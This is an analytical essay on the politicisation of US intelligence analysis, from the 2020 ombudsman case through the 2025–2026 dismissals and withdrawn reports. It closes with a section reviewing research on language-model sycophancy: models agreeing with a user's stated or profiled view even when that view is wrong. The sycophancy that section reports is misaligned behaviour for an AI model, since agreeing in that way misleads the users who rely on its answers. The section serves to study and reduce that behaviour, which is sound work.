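The task force's comparison comes close to testing whether analysts who answer to the policymaker are less accurate than more independent analysts working on the same questions, which the earlier cases could not settle. Central Command's analysts and those in Washington judged the same battles, and the command's reports were less accurate. But the task force chose which four campaigns to compare, saw only some of the reports it had asked for, and knew the outcomes when it read them. Its detailed comparisons remain classified. The command's leaders said they had information from the field that others lacked, which, if true, should have made their reports more accurate.

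Directive 203 would make a better test possible because it gives words like "likely" a numerical meaning. An analyst who writes that a city will "likely" fall by a certain date is giving a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. An evaluator could score hundreds of such statements from two groups of analysts, as Chang and colleagues scored forecasters in their tournament, and see whether the group closer to the commander was more often wrong in the direction he preferred.

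### The 2020 election

In 2020 ODNI's ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, had to judge the leaders of his own organisation. Analysts at several agencies complained about how officials were handling intelligence on foreign interference in that year's presidential election. Almost all of them had first gone to their own managers, without success. The ombudsmen of three agencies then took the matter to Zulauf.

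Zulauf sent his findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 6 January 2021. He reported that ODNI officials had misrepresented the analysts' assessments, and that this had led to a widespread belief that leaders were politicizing intelligence on Russia and China. "Politicization need not be overt to be felt," he wrote. Analysts working on Russia were frustrated that managers slowed their reports or were reluctant to take them to policymakers.

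Zulauf also found fault with analysts working on China, who seemed hesitant to call Chinese activity interference. Some disagreed with the Trump administration's China policies and did not want their work used to support them. He treated this as a breach of the same rule on political independence. The CIA economists who misjudged the port of Sihanoukville had leaned against a policy in much the same way.

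John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the finding on China the next day when he argued that most analysts had understated Chinese influence. In March 2021, under a new president, the agencies judged that China had considered trying to change the election's outcome but had not done so. The National Intelligence Officer for cyber issues disagreed, and the published assessment included his view. Most analysts kept to their judgment after the administration that some of them disliked had left office, which suggests that dislike was not the main reason for it.

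The process depended a good deal on the people involved. Zulauf told Ratcliffe in person that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law and the directives. He carried a signed letter of resignation in case Ratcliffe tried to dismiss him. Ratcliffe let the report go out unchanged, but a less tolerant director or a less determined ombudsman could have ended the matter there. The report came two months after the vote, too late to help anyone who had relied on the disputed statements during the campaign.

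### Self-censorship

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?*, a study for the Pentagon. Its researchers interviewed nearly a dozen current and former intelligence officials and policymakers, according to The Intercept. They concluded that policymakers most often bias assessments to minimise the appearance of dissent, while the agencies tend to introduce bias "through self-censorship".

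The interviewees gave examples from both Republican and Democratic administrations. Under Trump, analysts tried to avoid conflict and accusations of belonging to a "deep state" working against him. One former official said agencies tired of being bullied "withdraw". John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, described "politicization by omission" under Obama, in which analysts left out subjects that might displease their superiors.

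The study has too few interviews to show which kind of bias is most common. Officials with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and people who censor themselves do not always notice it. Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024) also criticises the study for never answering the question in its title, whether trust has changed over time. The Intercept reports that over 65 per cent of the study's Central Command respondents believed their analysis had been distorted or suppressed in 2015. That is hard to reconcile with the 40 and 38 per cent in the two official reports, which are probably more reliable.

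The conclusion about self-censorship is more believable because other inquiries reached it independently. The CIA's internal review of its 1985 paper on the shooting of the Pope found people responding to what they thought senior managers wanted, and the Inspector General found the same behavior at Central Command thirty years later. Preference shielding could in principle prevent this kind of slanting. It is also the kind Directive 203 is least able to detect, because self-censorship results in either a report that meets every standard or no report at all.

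Anonymous surveys can detect self-censorship because they ask analysts about the papers they did not write as well as those they did. They measure what analysts believe, which may be mistaken, but even a mistaken belief that managers are slanting reports can make analysts hold back. Surveys achieve little if managers dismiss them, as some did at Central Command. In July 2026, Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) reported that a new survey had found CIA analysts worried about political influence on their work.

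## Dismissals and withdrawn reports in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Directive 203 sets standards for objective reports, and analysts can go to the ombudsman if a manager interferes, but neither protects an analyst whom the Director of National Intelligence decides to dismiss. This lack of protection began to matter after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Over the next two years, his administration dismissed senior analysts, withdrew finished reports and revoked security clearances. Officials said they were ridding the agencies of political bias, while critics said they were punishing unwelcome conclusions.

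### A question taken from a statute

Tren de Aragua is a gang that formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and later spread abroad with Venezuelan migrants. The administration wanted to deport its members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the government had last used in the Second World War to intern Japanese, German and Italian nationals. The Act lets the government expel foreigners whose home country is formally at war with the United States or has invaded it, as Savage, Barnes and Haberman explained in the New York Times. Congress had not declared war on Venezuela, so the administration had to treat the gang's arrival as an invasion by the Venezuelan state.

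Days after the inauguration, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, then an acting senior director on the National Security Council staff, passed on the request. She attributes the question to Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and writes that it matched the condition in the Act almost word for word. She is the main witness to that wording, and she has a grievance. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that she says the administration dismissed her in 2025 for being transgender. But the timing supports her account, because the White House was preparing its proclamation under the Act when it asked.

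Anyone who knew the Act could tell from the question that the White House needed a "yes", because only that answer would meet the legal test. If Miller had instead asked for everything the agencies knew about relations between the gang and the government, he would have revealed less about his hopes and probably learned more.

The Council answered something close to that broader question. It finished its first assessment on 26 February 2025 and revised it in April. The US government released the revised version, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), in May. Emily Harding summarises the judgments in *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, written for CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Council judged that Venezuela's leaders probably sometimes tolerated the gang and that some officials might cooperate with it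 for money. But the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating and "is not directing TDA movement to and operations in the United States".

The Council gave several reasons. The regime regarded the gang as a threat to its own rule and had cleared it out of its prison base in 2023, though low-level officials may have helped its leaders escape. The gang's cells were small and loosely organised. The agencies had also not found the messages or payments they would expect if the government were in charge.

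FBI analysts agreed with the main judgment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members travel to the United States and used others as proxies elsewhere in the Americas. The analysts relied on interviews with detained migrants, who most other agencies thought had reasons to give incriminating answers. The Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S* (2025) describes a January 2025 memo in which the FBI said the regime was enabling the gang's expansion. The FBI therefore held a version of this view before the pressure began, and its partial dissent was not a response to that pressure.

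### The request to "rethink" the answer

On 15 March Trump proclaimed that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". The Council had told the White House the opposite. According to published accounts, nobody pressed the Council to change its assessment until the New York Times reported the contradiction on 20 March. This sequence fits Rovner's theory that a leader can ignore an unwelcome assessment until it threatens a policy he has publicly committed to.

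The Justice Department opened a criminal leak investigation the next day. On 24 March Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, emailed Michael Collins, the Council's acting head, and several others. According to Savage and colleagues, who spoke to people briefed on the emails, Kent told them to "rethink" the assessment and write a new one within the week that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that sending a flood of migrants, some of them gang members, was in itself a hostile act, even if Venezuela's government was not "specifically tasking or enabling" the gang's operations. The Act seemed to require that the government be directing the gang, and Kent came close to conceding that it was not.

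On 3 April Joe Kent asked for more rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. He also asked for more on President Biden's border policies, and said the request was not political, though some people might see it that way.

His defenders say he wanted the paper to show more of what the agencies knew. NDTV reported that Gabbard's office called Reuters' account of the exchange "false and fabricated". Harding offers another innocent explanation, that a month had passed and interviews with detained migrants had produced new information. Policymakers may properly ask analysts to look again, as Davis taught at the CIA. But the FBI dated the reporting behind its dissent to February 2024, a year before the first assessment, so the evidence in dispute may not have been new. New evidence also would not explain a wish to keep the document from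 being used against the president.

Collins agreed to write a new assessment and accepted some of Joe Kent's edits. The version of 7 April had more context but kept the central judgment of the earlier one, even though the Council's superiors had made their wishes explicit in between. This is good evidence that knowing a preference does not always change analysts' judgment. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the analysts could probably guess from the start what answer their superiors wanted.

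Curlee writes that Collins "held firm". Savage and colleagues describe something closer to a compromise, and report that Joe Kent was happy with the final text and ordered it declassified. In the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim*, Gabbard's office presented the text as a vindication, saying that the gang was acting with the Maduro regime's support. Within days of the release on 5 May, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy. Just Security reports that her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" removed for "politicizing intelligence". Harding, who notes their decades of service, finds that charge extremely hard to believe.

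If Curlee is right that Collins lost his post over the assessment, accepting his superiors' edits did not protect his job. Whether Trump used the Act lawfully is still unresolved. An appeals court dismissed a challenge to the deportations in August 2026 without deciding that question, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026).

### Iran's weapons and the damage to them

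In March 2025 Gabbard presented the agencies' judgment that Iran was not trying to build a nuclear weapon. In June, with an attack on Iran under discussion, Trump rejected that judgment, telling reporters, "I don't care what she said" (quoted in Betts, *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*). Gabbard then said that people had taken the earlier assessment out of context, and that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months". *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (Tompkins) lists the episode among the year's disputes without taking a side.

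Gabbard's two statements do not contradict each other, because a country can be weeks from a bomb without having decided to build one. The emphasis shifted from Iran not building a weapon in March to how quickly it could build one in June. A policymaker deciding whether to attack needs both facts, but the public heard each one when someone found it useful to stress it.

Later that month American forces struck Iran's nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed the damage as less than Trump had claimed, in a document it labelled preliminary and of low confidence. The agency had disclosed how weak its evidence was, as Directive 203 requires, but the administration still repudiated the assessment after someone leaked it to the press and its conclusion embarrassed the president.

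The administration later removed the agency's director. Curlee says it did so because his agency's damage assessments contradicted the president. The sequence of events supports her reading of the motive but doesn't prove it. The assessment appeared about a month after Gabbard dismissed the heads of the Council, which is evidence that analysts had not yet stopped writing unwelcome assessments.

Much less is public about the analysis that preceded the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Curlee infers that the White House had shut analysts out or ignored them, because it seemed surprised that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz and that the regime could outlive its supreme leader. This is weak evidence, since officials can be surprised by something their analysts warned them about. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence research institute RUSI,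 likewise argues that the agencies had little influence on the White House's decisions, although American intelligence dominated the war itself.

The best-established fact is that none of the Council's recent assessments had focused on the Iran war, according to five current and former officials who spoke to Banco and Landay. That does not show what the CIA's own analysts wrote for the president. If they gave clear warnings and nobody listened, the failure came after they had finished their work, and keeping them ignorant of the president's wishes would not have prevented it.

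### The administration's case: the 2016 assessment

Officials in the second Trump administration say the agencies were politicized before they took office. Their main example is the assessment, finished in the last days of the Obama administration, that Russia had secretly worked to get Trump elected in 2016. In July 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe declassified an internal review of how the agencies wrote it. He blamed the agency heads at the time for "a politically charged environment that triggered an atypical analytic process".

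Curlee, a critic of the administration, accepts that the review identified real problems. The drafters worked on a tight schedule. Access to the evidence was restricted too tightly, so few colleagues could see it and challenge it. Agency leaders also overrode senior analysts' objections and included the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. Earlier failures had similar problems. The 2002 Iraq estimate was also hurried, and need-to-know rules around the Bay of Pigs invasion also kept knowledgeable people from testing the planners' assumptions.

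Brian O'Neill, a former senior officer who reviewed articles for the President's Daily Brief, replies in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* (The Contrarian) that Ratcliffe's description went well beyond the review. By his account, the reviewers found an accelerated process with heavy involvement by leaders, but also strong adherence to analytic standards. He adds that they did not repudiate the finding that Russia had interfered. The assessment's retired principal author said no superior had interfered with the findings on Russia, and called the review "100 percent a political move designed to placate President Trump". The bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee had also examined and endorsed the assessment.

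Gabbard went further than Ratcliffe and accused President Obama of ordering a narrative he "knew to be false". The Justice Department sought a grand jury investigation of former officials, including John Brennan, who ran the CIA in 2016. Betts, a political scientist who has written on politicization for decades, expects the charges to fail but doubts that either party will accept the other's evidence.

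The procedural faults are well established, since critics of the administration concede them. They are a good reason to give drafters more time and let more analysts see the sources, but they do not show that the main conclusion was wrong or that anyone invented it.

### Nineteen withdrawn reports

In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantively revised because they fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that the president appoints, had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. An internal review under Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, agreed with the selection. Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely no room for bias in our work" and that the agency had a duty to correct the record when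 it found that analysts had compromised their rigour.

Withdrawing the reports would be right if analysts had written them to please earlier presidents, because such reports would mislead later readers. But the agency published redacted copies of only three, so outsiders cannot judge the other sixteen.

| Report | Published | President at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa | January 2015 | Obama |
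| Contraceptive shortages during the pandemic and economic development | July 2020 | Trump |
| Women's role in white extremist recruitment | October 2021 | Biden |

Former officials who read the three reports told reporters that they reflected the priorities of past administrations and had no basic methodological flaws. O'Neill agreed, finding clear judgments, cited evidence and no attempt to tell policymakers what to do. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) focuses its defence on the report about women in extremist groups. That report dealt with supporters of two organisations that Trump's own counterterrorism strategy had named in 2018, and its main judgment, that women were becoming important as propagandists and recruiters, has held up. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, an American woman who had recruited and produced propaganda for an extremist network, to 30 years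 in prison.

Stabile also notes that the board's members included Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing the agencies' work on 2016, and Katie Miller, the wife of Stephen Miller. Like the outside panel that reviewed estimates of the Soviet Union in 1976, the reviewers had known opinions, and nobody appointed a second group to argue the other side.

The administration's best argument is that a report can meet every standard and still exist only because an earlier White House was interested in its topic. But policymakers are supposed to set priorities, and analysts are supposed to answer them. Tompkins, who has worked in both intelligence and policy posts, thinks no clear line separates responding to readers' priorities from yielding to their politics. He notes that the prominence of topics such as climate change and immigration in the agencies' annual threat assessment has varied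 with what readers would welcome. If such responsiveness counts as bias, few reports from any administration would be free of it.

In July 2026 the White House went from withdrawing reports to publishing raw intelligence. Trump claimed in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and released documents to support the claim. One was a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat him. According to Curlee, the note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources. The agencies' joint assessment had concluded that China did not try to affect the result. Feith's staff had also reread raw reports in 2002 to bypass the agencies' judgment on Iraq and al-Qaeda, but they presented their version to officials in private.

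### Why hiding the preference would not have helped

In the economists' models, hiding a policymaker's preference works because an adviser who cannot tell which answer is wanted has no reason to slant her own. By mid-2026, analysts knew which answers Trump wanted. He had stated his view on Venezuela in a proclamation and his view on Iran to reporters, and according to Curlee he was calling intelligence that contradicted him "treason". Removing his preferences from every official request would not have hidden them from analysts.

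Punishment after the fact would cause another problem even if the president's preferences could be kept secret from analysts. Suppose an analyst thinks an unwelcome report has a one-in-ten chance of ending her career, which she values at 100. Writing one then carries an expected loss of 10, while dropping the subject means a loss of 3 in wasted work and self-respect. If she knows what the president wants, she writes when the evidence supports him and drops the subject when it does not.

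If his preference is perfectly hidden and either answer is equally likely to be the unwelcome one, she expects to lose 5 by reporting honestly, whatever she concludes. That is still more than the 3 she loses by dropping the subject, so she drops it every time, and the president learns even less than before. Hiding the preference helps only when the danger is smaller. If the chance of dismissal were one in twenty, she would expect to lose 5 from a report she knew was unwelcome, and she would drop it. If she did not know his preference, she would expect to lose 2.5 from an honest report, and she would write it.

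The 19 withdrawn reports come close to this situation, because an analyst writing about contraceptives in 2020 could not have known what a board would object to in 2026. The CIA's announcement mentions no penalty for the people who wrote the reports. But Gabbard had revoked 37 clearances in August 2025, many of them held by people who had worked on the 2016 assessment, so analysts had reason to think they could still lose their livelihood over old work. An analyst who expects such reviews can protect herself only by avoiding subjects that a later president might dislike, since pleasing the current one is not enough.

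Sherman Kent's institutional separation of analysts from policymakers was meant to remove this threat, and it worked best at the CIA, which has no parent department. Betts thinks the CIA's autonomy now seems to have disappeared.

### Surveys of analysts

Two former officials and one current official told Banco and Landay that some analysts avoided writing assessments at odds with the White House because they feared retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects these analysts avoided. Curlee told the same reporters that analysts still do the work but the White House has made them irrelevant. Both accounts may be true, but of different offices.

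The CIA's ombudsman surveys the agency's analysts every year. Shane Harris reported on the latest survey in The Atlantic in July 2026. In a passage quoted by Outside the Beltway, he writes that the number of analysts concerned about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return, and that some described acute pressure to reach preferred outcomes. According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), respondents particularly objected to Gabbard's revocation of the clearances, and also cited the president's misrepresentation of intelligence and his orders to look for evidence that the 2020 election had been stolen.

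The survey has serious limits. The CIA has not published it, and Harris relied on several people who described it to him anonymously. Answering was voluntary, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and he could not establish how many of the thousands of eligible employees did. "Significantly" could describe a small rise or a large one. The question also concerned worry about influence, and analysts who worry about it may still write honest reports.

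A separate survey, which the law requires across all the agencies, seems to point the same way. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it showed that in 2025 the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure", according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). Himes opposes the administration and was describing unpublished results. He said he was working to declassify other internal reporting on the subject. Until the agencies release figures by year and by office, the surveys support the claim that fear has grown, but they cannot show how much analysis it has suppressed.

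### The slowing of joint work

The decline in cooperation between agencies is easier to document than analysts' fears. Banco and Landay, who interviewed eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, reported on 3 November 2026 that intelligence sharing had slowed and in some cases stopped for a time. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the Council, which had relied on it heavily for Iran and Russia. The Council also lost staff, and Gabbard cut her whole office by about 40 per cent. The number of reports combining the agencies' views fell.

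Conflict between institutions was part of the cause. After Gabbard revoked the clearances, relations between her office and the CIA became so bad that the White House chief of staff intervened several times. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Her team accused lawmakers of leaking. In a separate dispute, the FBI for several weeks withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center, which Joe Kent was then running.

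The agencies dispute parts of this account. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the Council's work and in the President's Daily Brief. Gabbard's former office said the Council's output had stayed close to "historic trendlines". One official said the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again in recent months.

One possible advantage of separate work, following from Hanson's argument about yes-men, is that one agency's guess about the president's wishes is less likely to reach the others. That would help only if agencies had different ideas of what he wanted, and in this period they all heard the same speeches. Readers also lose comparisons like the one in the Venezuela assessment, which showed that the FBI trusted the detained migrants and most other agencies did not. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that without coordination officials could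 each choose the agency that suited them, as Bolton's office had done in 2002.

### New leaders and proposed protections

Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, his housing finance official, and in August Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became director. Clayton has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats, which Gabbard's office had stopped in 2025. A US official told Banco and Landay that Clayton recognised the Council's value, whereas Gabbard had not used it. It is too early to tell whether analysts feel safer under Clayton.

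Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Himes will become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027. He plans to investigate firings he considers retaliation and whether analysts have censored themselves, but he has not announced a bill.

Curlee has suggested that Congress could write the analytic standards into law and require a director who recalls a report to explain why in writing, tell the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents. A bill could also give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections, require written notification when anyone removes the Council's head, and make an appeal panel's findings on revoked clearances binding. These measures would make punishing an analyst slower and more public without hiding anything from analysts. In the calculation above, that reduces what an analyst risks by writing an unwelcome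 report. But Curlee doubts that statutes can restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

Tompkins suggests that on contested subjects analysts could set out the evidence for and against every explanation, or issue narrow judgments separately and leave policymakers to combine them. A paper on whether Iraq's aluminium tubes suited a centrifuge would have attracted less pressure than one on whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. But if every paper had been narrow, analysts and policymakers might have found it harder to notice, as the State Department's bureau did, that the conclusion about the nuclear programme lacked support.

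Betts suggests that a president might choose an intelligence director from the other party, or that Congress might give intelligence directors fixed terms like the FBI director's. A fixed term is weak protection on its own, since Trump dismissed James Comey from the FBI in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term.

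## Language models as advisers that can be kept from knowing the user's view

By the summer of 2026, analysts in American agencies could hardly avoid knowing which answers the president wanted. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is easier to shield from its user's view, because it starts a conversation with only its training and the text that the user or the software supplies. Users who want an independent answer can leave out their own opinion. They can also ask the same question twice, once with the opinion and once without, and compare the answers.

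Researchers measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's apparent view even when that makes its answers less accurate, by comparing its answers with and without that view in the prompt. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a small example in which an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged whether someone who picked up food without tipping was in the wrong. It answered no in 14 of 15 attempts when asked neutrally, but yes in 4 of 5 when told that the user thought the person was in the wrong.

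### Why training on approval can teach agreement

Developers often train models on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers fit a scoring program to these choices, then adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If people tended to pick answers that agreed with the prompt, such answers will score higher and the training will make the model agree more often.

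Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training with human feedback makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false claim. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e raised to the power of the score gap (agreement minus correction) times the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time, and agreement scores one point higher than correction. Training at strength 1 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40 per cent of the time, and at strength 2 it agrees 65 per cent of the time. A model that is already sure of the fact and agrees only 1 per cent of the time would rise to less than 3 per cent at strength 1. If correction scored one point higher instead, training at strength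 1 would cut the first model's agreement from 20 to 8 per cent.

They then took questions in which the user held a false belief and, for each one, used publicly available programs to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

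The people who choose between models' answers may be less to blame than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines three large collections of human choices. In the collection where people most favoured agreement, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time. In the collection where they favoured it least, the two figures were nearly equal. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

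The preference for agreeable answers also depended on who was choosing. When the user had made a false claim about morals or personal relations, people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In another dataset, annotators in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Developers also use language models as judges, and these judges can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for attractive qualities such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such rules went along with 39.9 per cent of claims that needed correcting, against 36.9 per cent for one trained on opposite rules. The researchers picked qualities likely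 to show the effect, so the usual difference is probably even smaller.

The scoring used in training has much the same effect as the boss in the yes-men model, who teaches the worker to copy his estimate by rewarding answers close to it. But an analyst expects the reward, while a model talking to a user gains nothing by pleasing that user and seems to do so out of a habit left by its training.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found some evidence that a user's view sways language models regardless of who will see the answer. They told four models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false suggestion moved the models by about the same amount in both cases. By contrast, people in a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues shifted towards the views of someone they expected to talk to.

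### Stating an opinion and asking a question

The simplest tests add a wrong opinion to a question that has a correct answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Random guessing would have chosen that option a quarter of the time.

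The researchers also had the imaginary user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate student or an expert such as a professor. This changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 points. The models' internal patterns of activity for beginners and experts largely overlapped, so the models hardly represented the difference. Attributing the opinion to other people ("They believe...") reduced agreement.

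Models much more capable than those in the 2025 study do weigh sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers attributed the same wrong answer to the user, to an unnamed third party, or to a more authoritative source such as an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models followed the authoritative sources far more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. They still followed the user somewhat more than the third party. The 2025 experiment varied what users claimed about themselves, so both results can be right.

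In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They also rewrote each question in ten ways that were not questions, which made 440 prompts in total. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Other versions expressed a belief or a conviction, either in the first person or as the view of "the user". Half of the ten versions were negative.

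GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the prompts, and two of these models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Answers to questions scored near zero, and answers to the other versions scored higher by 24% of the scale. Among those other versions, answers to beliefs scored well above answers to plain statements, and answers to convictions scored slightly above answers to beliefs. Answers also scored higher when the prompt gave a view in the first person than when it attributed the same view to "the user".

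Part of the gap between questions and statements comes from the test itself, because an answer to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with, so the judges had little to mark down. The researchers' attempts to reduce sycophancy are more revealing because every prompt in them started with the user asserting something. The table gives statistical estimates from these attempts, not points on the 15-point scale. Lower estimates mean less sycophancy.

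| Treatment of the user's statement | Does the answering model see the original? | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1.13 |
| The prompt tells the model not to be sycophantic | Yes | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | Yes | 0.16 |
| One model rewrites it as a question and another answers | No | −0.55 |

The last row is almost pure preference shielding, and it worked best. Telling the model to ignore the pressure helped much less than removing the pressure from the text it answered. The UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. It notes that the study covered only single exchanges on topics without a clear factual answer. Less flattery therefore does not show that the advice was better.

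Newer models react differently to signs of the user's view, though not always in ways that help. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including releases up to early October 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as choosing a cat's name. Each model had to answer yes or no about both options, so its own taste cancelled out. Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user ended a sentence with "right?", while many recent ones agreed much less. Compared with a neutral question, agreement fell by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

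When a user instead said he had settled on one option and asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average across all of them. The models that had resisted "right?" also agreed more here. Parikh concludes that they react to the form of the sentence. They also agreed more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with a confident "right?", which seems to contradict the British finding about certainty. But the rise in agreement after a stated decision fits that finding, and a model can also say yes to "maybe?" about both options.

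A developer who trains a model to resist one telltale phrase may only teach it to recognise that phrase. The user's wish can still leak through in other words. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that all 11 models asked to identify the side a text favoured did so more than 80 per cent of the time, even from implicit cues.

A neutral question can also produce an uninformative answer. Models answered yes to Parikh's question "Should I go with...?" 71 per cent of the time, averaged over both options, so they must often have answered yes to both. A person who asked about only one option would not have noticed.

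### Memory and user profiles

Many chatbots keep notes on their users and add them to later conversations. Even when a user asks a neutral question, the model may be able to guess the answer he would like from something he said weeks earlier.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, sending about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted how often a model did not suggest that the user was at fault in any way.

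With no information about the student using them, the models were too agreeable between 30 and 73 per cent of the time. A profile summarising two weeks of the student's conversations raised the rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the researchers suspect caused much of the increase. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile or the conversations. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so length alone can make a model more agreeable.

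In a second test in the same study, two of the models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's past conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could work out what those views were. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 per cent.

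Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to endorse an invented user's claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different invented person had little effect. Putting a long series of unrelated mathematics and science questions between the profile and the message reduced the increase to 2.4 points.

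Personal information can also make a model more critical. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short, randomly generated character sketches of the user. A judging model then compared each answer with one written without the sketch. When the user asked for personal advice, the answers with a sketch were warmer and more hedged, but they were more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 per cent of comparisons. In debates, where the user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, the answers with a sketch were more open to the user's opinion in 70 per cent of comparisons.

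Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to role, since an adviser can use knowledge of the person to offer a better diagnosis, while a conversation partner uses it to find common ground. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on invented users and judgments from a single model.

Kelley and Riedl also used Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the writer, but found no consistent change in whom the models held responsible, whereas Jain and colleagues had found large changes. The difference probably comes mostly from the profiles. Kelley and Riedl's were random sketches that had little to do with the user's problem, much like the profile of a different person in the Meta experiment. Jain and colleagues' profiles were based on real conversations and came with an instruction to use them.

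Leaving out personal information can produce worse advice. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rated the safety of models' health advice on a seven-point scale, with and without information about the user. Advice to moderately vulnerable users scored 5 when the judges lacked this information and about 4 when they had it. Someone asking about a diet may have an eating disorder, for example, and a model cannot take that into account without being given the information.

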